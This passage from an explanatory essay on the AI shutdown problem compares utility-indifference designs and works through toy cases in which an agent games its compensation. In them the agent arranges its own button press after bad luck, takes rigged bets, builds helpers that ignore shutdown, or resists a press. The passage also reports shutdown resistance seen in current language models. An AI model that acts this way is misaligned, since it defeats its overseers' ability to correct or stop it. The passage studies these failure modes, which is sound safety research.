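The agent correctly maximises the utility function its designers gave it, and they didn't install a false belief or a faulty rule for choosing. But because it chooses its first act as if nobody will press the button, it can look like an agent that wants only UN and reasons badly. This makes its resemblance to evidential decision theory seem closer than it is.

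News management enters through the compensation term, whose bonus is the desirability, in Jeffrey's sense, of the news that the button stays unpressed, measured by UN. Once the agent has built the arm, that news implies heads. But the agent receives the bonus on tails, when it would have scored 0 if the button had stayed unpressed. Soares and colleagues suggest counterfactual reasoning as a possible cure, but it can work only if the designer uses it in calculating f.

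## Changing the compensation so that tying the button to bad luck gains nothing

After a press, the compensation term gives the agent its average normal utility over the cases without a press. The arm raises that average by pressing the button on tails, which leaves only heads among those cases. A designer can try to fix this by calculating the compensation from cases that the agent can't select.

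### A signal that sometimes fails

Armstrong's 2010 proposal compared worlds that differ in a random event, whereas the 2015 version compares worlds with and without a press. To apply his idea to the button, suppose that a press normally takes effect, but that a rare event outside the agent's control sometimes blocks the signal. The agent then carries on as if nobody had pressed. Its utility function becomes:

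- without a press, or if the event blocks the signal: U = UN
- if the press takes effect: U = US + E[UN | press, blocked; a1] − E[US | press, not blocked; a1]

The US terms cancel as before, which leaves

E[U; a1] = P(no press; a1) × E[UN | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × E[UN | press, blocked; a1].

The agent now values a press by the cases in which the button is pressed and the agent carries on anyway. If it has built the arm, all of those cases are tails and score 0, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin. The lottery ticket is worth −0.9 with or without a device that presses the button when the ticket loses. In general, if the event is independent of everything that matters to UN, the blocked presses are a fair sample of all presses, and the agent expects the plain average of UN.

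This works only if the agent can't influence the event. If the agent could make the signal fail exactly when its ticket won, it would make sure the button was pressed. The ticket would then have won in every case where the signal was blocked, so the agent would value the ticket at 99 again.

The agent can bet even on an event it can't influence. Suppose the event blocks one signal in 1,000. The agent makes sure that someone presses the button, and offers a bet in which it loses all its assets, A, if the signal gets through and wins 10A if the event blocks it. The bet's expected value is 0.999 × (−A) + 0.001 × 10A = −0.989A. But the agent counts only the blocked cases, so it values the bet at +10A. Fair odds would pay it 999A, so other people would be glad to accept.

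The agent wants this bet once the probability of a button press exceeds about 9%, and values it more as that probability rises. It therefore again has a reason to cause a press, this time to make a bad bet look good.

### Setting the button by fiat

The counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested changes how the compensation is calculated. In a causal model, do(no press) means setting the button to "no press" directly, which cuts its links to its usual causes, including people and mechanical arms. After a press, the designer can give the agent E[UN | do(no press); a1] instead of E[UN | no press; a1]. Under the intervention, the button stays unpressed on tails as well as heads, so this average is 5 even if the agent has built the arm.

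A smaller incentive remains, because the compensation depends only on the first act, not on how the coin landed. Suppose shutdown is worth 0. An agent that watches expects 5 whether or not the button is pressed. An agent that builds the arm gets 10 on heads and 5 in compensation on tails, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. It would still give up as much as 2.5 units of UN to build the arm.

In the earlier test, the spurious gain was the covariance divided by the probability of no press. Here it is the covariance alone, which is much smaller when a press is very likely. The device raises the value of the lottery ticket only from −0.9 to about −0.8, so the agent doesn't buy it. This payment stops the wild gambles but still leaves the agent a reason to have its button pressed after ordinary setbacks.

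The extra 2.5 arises because the agent keeps its actual score on heads but receives an average on tails. Carey and Everitt describe a design called causal indifference that uses interventions for both utilities. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[UN | do(no press)] + E[US | do(press)].

Neither term depends on the real connection between the coin and the button, so watching and building the arm both score 5. Carey and Everitt credit the idea to Jessica Taylor, whose 2016 post on it is titled *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*. Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also relies on interventions. He presents it as a way past the obstacles in the 2015 work, not as a solution to the whole shutdown problem.

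Interventions make the agent vulnerable to a different bet. Suppose a press is certain, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it pays 1 now and receives 2 if the button variable is "no press". The agent will lose 1 if it accepts. But do(no press) sets the variable to "no press", so the agent counts a gain of 1 and takes the deal.

The agent might refuse a similar deal that depended on whether people physically push the button. If the model treats their movements as separate from the variable, the intervention doesn't change those movements, so the agent still expects to lose by taking the deal. An adversary can still tie the deal to the variable itself. The designer could make the agent reason as if nothing else can depend on that variable, but it is hard to see how to do this without damaging the agent's picture of the world.

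### Paying according to the agent's actual luck

A simpler repair bases the payment on what the agent has observed by the time of the press, including its luck:

- without a press: U = UN
- after a press: U = US + max UN(a1, o) − max US(a1, o)

Each maximum is the best score that any second act could achieve, given the first act a1 and the observation o. After a press, the agent chooses the best act by US, so the US terms cancel and it receives max UN(a1, o). Without a press, it chooses the best act by UN and receives the same amount, so a press neither helps nor harms it, whatever it observes.

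In the coin example, tails is worth 0 whether or not someone presses the button. The arm scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and any utility lost by using it makes it worse. This follows from the law of total expectation, by which an overall average equals the averages of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The arm moves tails from the cases without a press to the cases with one. This raises the average without a press and lowers the average with one, but the overall average stays the same.

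The table compares the designs, with shutdown worth 0.

| Compensation | Watch the coin | Build the arm | Buy the ticket and build the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original f | 5 | 10 | 99 |
| Random event blocks the signal | 5 | 5 | −0.9 |
| Payment uses do(no press) | 5 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Causal indifference | 5 | 5 | −0.9 |
| Observation-specific | 5 | 5 | −0.9 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved a related result for their reward-switching agent, which acts over many steps and switches rewards at a fixed time. The agent acts optimally for the old reward until the switch and for the new reward afterwards. Its corrective reward depends on the full history up to the switch, so the correction reflects the agent's luck.

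One example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It can judge age by appearance, which is right two-thirds of the time. It earns 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards for the two jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, which yields 0.99 per person, against about 0.5 for judging honestly. With the corrective reward, the extra drinks it could serve later no longer affect whom it gives wristbands to, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. It later serves whoever is wearing one.

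Another example applies the same rule to a change of goal that can come at any moment. It comes from a reader's reply to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025), a post containing Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the shutdown problem. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when someone presses it, his reward rises by £10 to make up for the extra time.

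The calculation includes the traffic at that moment. If Bob is stuck in a jam, a press doesn't restore the time he has lost, so he has no reason to arrange one. The reader thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions, and wondered why the book described it as open.

The reader seems to be right about that narrow problem. If the compensation always equals what the agent could still have achieved by carrying on, the agent can't gain by choosing when the button is pressed. But the compensation has to be accurate. Suppose that after a setback carrying on is worth 2, but the formula gives 6. The agent then gains 4 from a press, and will look for situations in which the formula overestimates the value of carrying on. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the designer should calculate the compensation with the agent's own model of the world. The agent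 then sees no such errors, though the model may still be wrong.

They also warn that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, so they suggest leaving the agent a small share of the new reward. This is harmless when the switch comes at a fixed time, but a shutdown button has no fixed time. If shutdown is worth 20 and the agent keeps 1% of that value, a press is worth 0.2 more than no press, and the agent again has a slight reason to cause a press.

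### What the agent still neglects

Bob wouldn't give up even one minute to take a route that passes near both the bridge and the cathedral. An agent with observation-specific compensation is just as unprepared for shutdown, because US no longer affects its first choice.

This affects the machines it builds. Suppose building helpers that obey the shutdown command gives the agent 0.01 less utility than building helpers that don't. The agent builds the ones that don't. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down but its helpers carry on, which US might score at −1,000. The compensation subtracts that score, which adds 1,000 and cancels the loss. So the agent still fails the fourth requirement, that its helpers and successors obey the shutdown command too. As Carey and Everitt note, an indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain equipment it would need only during a shutdown, or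 to make sure people give it the right instruction.

Causal indifference does better here because US remains in the objective, so unstoppable helpers lower the agent's score. To prove that each design keeps the agent under its user's control, Carey and Everitt need different assumptions. For utility indifference, they have to assume that the agent can still obey after any first choice that is best by UN, while for causal indifference they need only assume that at least one policy obeys. But a causally indifferent agent still has no incentive to keep its user properly informed.

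A designer could also put US back into the observation-specific version by giving it a fixed weight, p:

- without a press: U = (1 − p) × UN + p × max US(a1, o)
- after a press: U = p × US + (1 − p) × max UN(a1, o)

The agent still gains nothing from the arm, because each observation is worth the same with or without a press. If p is 0.01, building unstoppable helpers loses the agent 10 units through US and saves it about 0.01 through UN, so it builds obedient ones. But if unstoppable helpers raised UN by more than about 10.1, it would build those instead. An agent convinced that it had to take over the world to save the world might expect a far larger gain. Raising p enough to prevent this could make the agent neglect its ordinary work to prepare for shutdown.

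Observation-specific compensation also leads to strange choices about resources. Suppose a press has a probability of one half. The agent can have supplies worth 10 units of UN delivered if someone presses the button, or supplies worth 9 if nobody does. It values the first delivery at 5 and the second at 4.5, so it chooses supplies that will arrive only when it is about to shut down. Under the original compensation, the agent would have made the sensible choice, because it would have ignored everything that happens after a press.

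*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect such trouble from any version. The two deliveries make shutdown equally likely, and the paper proves that no agent can robustly and coherently make sane bets between such acts while also meeting a weak condition that indifference to shutdown seems to require.

The designer still has to specify UN, US and what counts as a press. The last is harder than it looks. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, but only 8 if the agent ignores a press, because people would then get in its way. If the formula is applied literally, the agent gets 8 after a press, so it would give up as much as 2 units to prevent one. To avoid this, the designer has to calculate what UN would have been if the same events had not counted as a press, which again requires a counterfactual.

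### Recent judgements

Yudkowsky and Soares remain pessimistic. In the text Raemon posted, they recall workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, at which nobody found a really good idea. They concede that far more people have worked on string theory than on this problem.

Several readers doubted that the toy model's difficulties carry over to real systems. Jan Kulveit objected that the toy problem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and keeps its beliefs separate from its goals. He thinks these assumptions are a poor description of people, companies and language models, and may make the problem look unsolvable. Others replied that expected utility is still the best available theory of rational agents. Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, accepts that theory and considers the task hard and risky, but thinks it may not need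 a major theoretical breakthrough.

Nayebi argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) that utility indifference removes some shutdown incentives but doesn't secure honesty or obedient successors. Nayebi's alternative ranks five utilities, with deference to people at the top and the ordinary task at the bottom. The agent's deference score is +1 for waiting for a person's approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down. This score is the same whether the person says yes or no, so it needs no compensation. But people have to review every action, and the agent strictly prefers to wait, so it isn't indifferent.

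Thorstad doesn't require agents to avoid causing their own shutdown, a requirement that the arm violates, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. This exception is reasonable, but it wouldn't cover the arm, which responds to bad luck as measured by a score that the designers don't trust.

He also thinks that some remedies for shutdown resistance reduce performance too much. His example is an agent trained to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In a small grid world, it chooses at random between lasting two steps and lasting five, even if it could collect far more coins by lasting longer. An agent with observation-specific compensation avoids this loss because it fully pursues UN until someone presses the button.

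Thorstad also finds the evidence from current models limited. He cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), who eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. A member of Palisade Research, which ran the original tests, replied in the comments on Raemon's post that confusion doesn't explain all the results. For example, moving the instructions from the user's prompt to the developer's made resistance more common.
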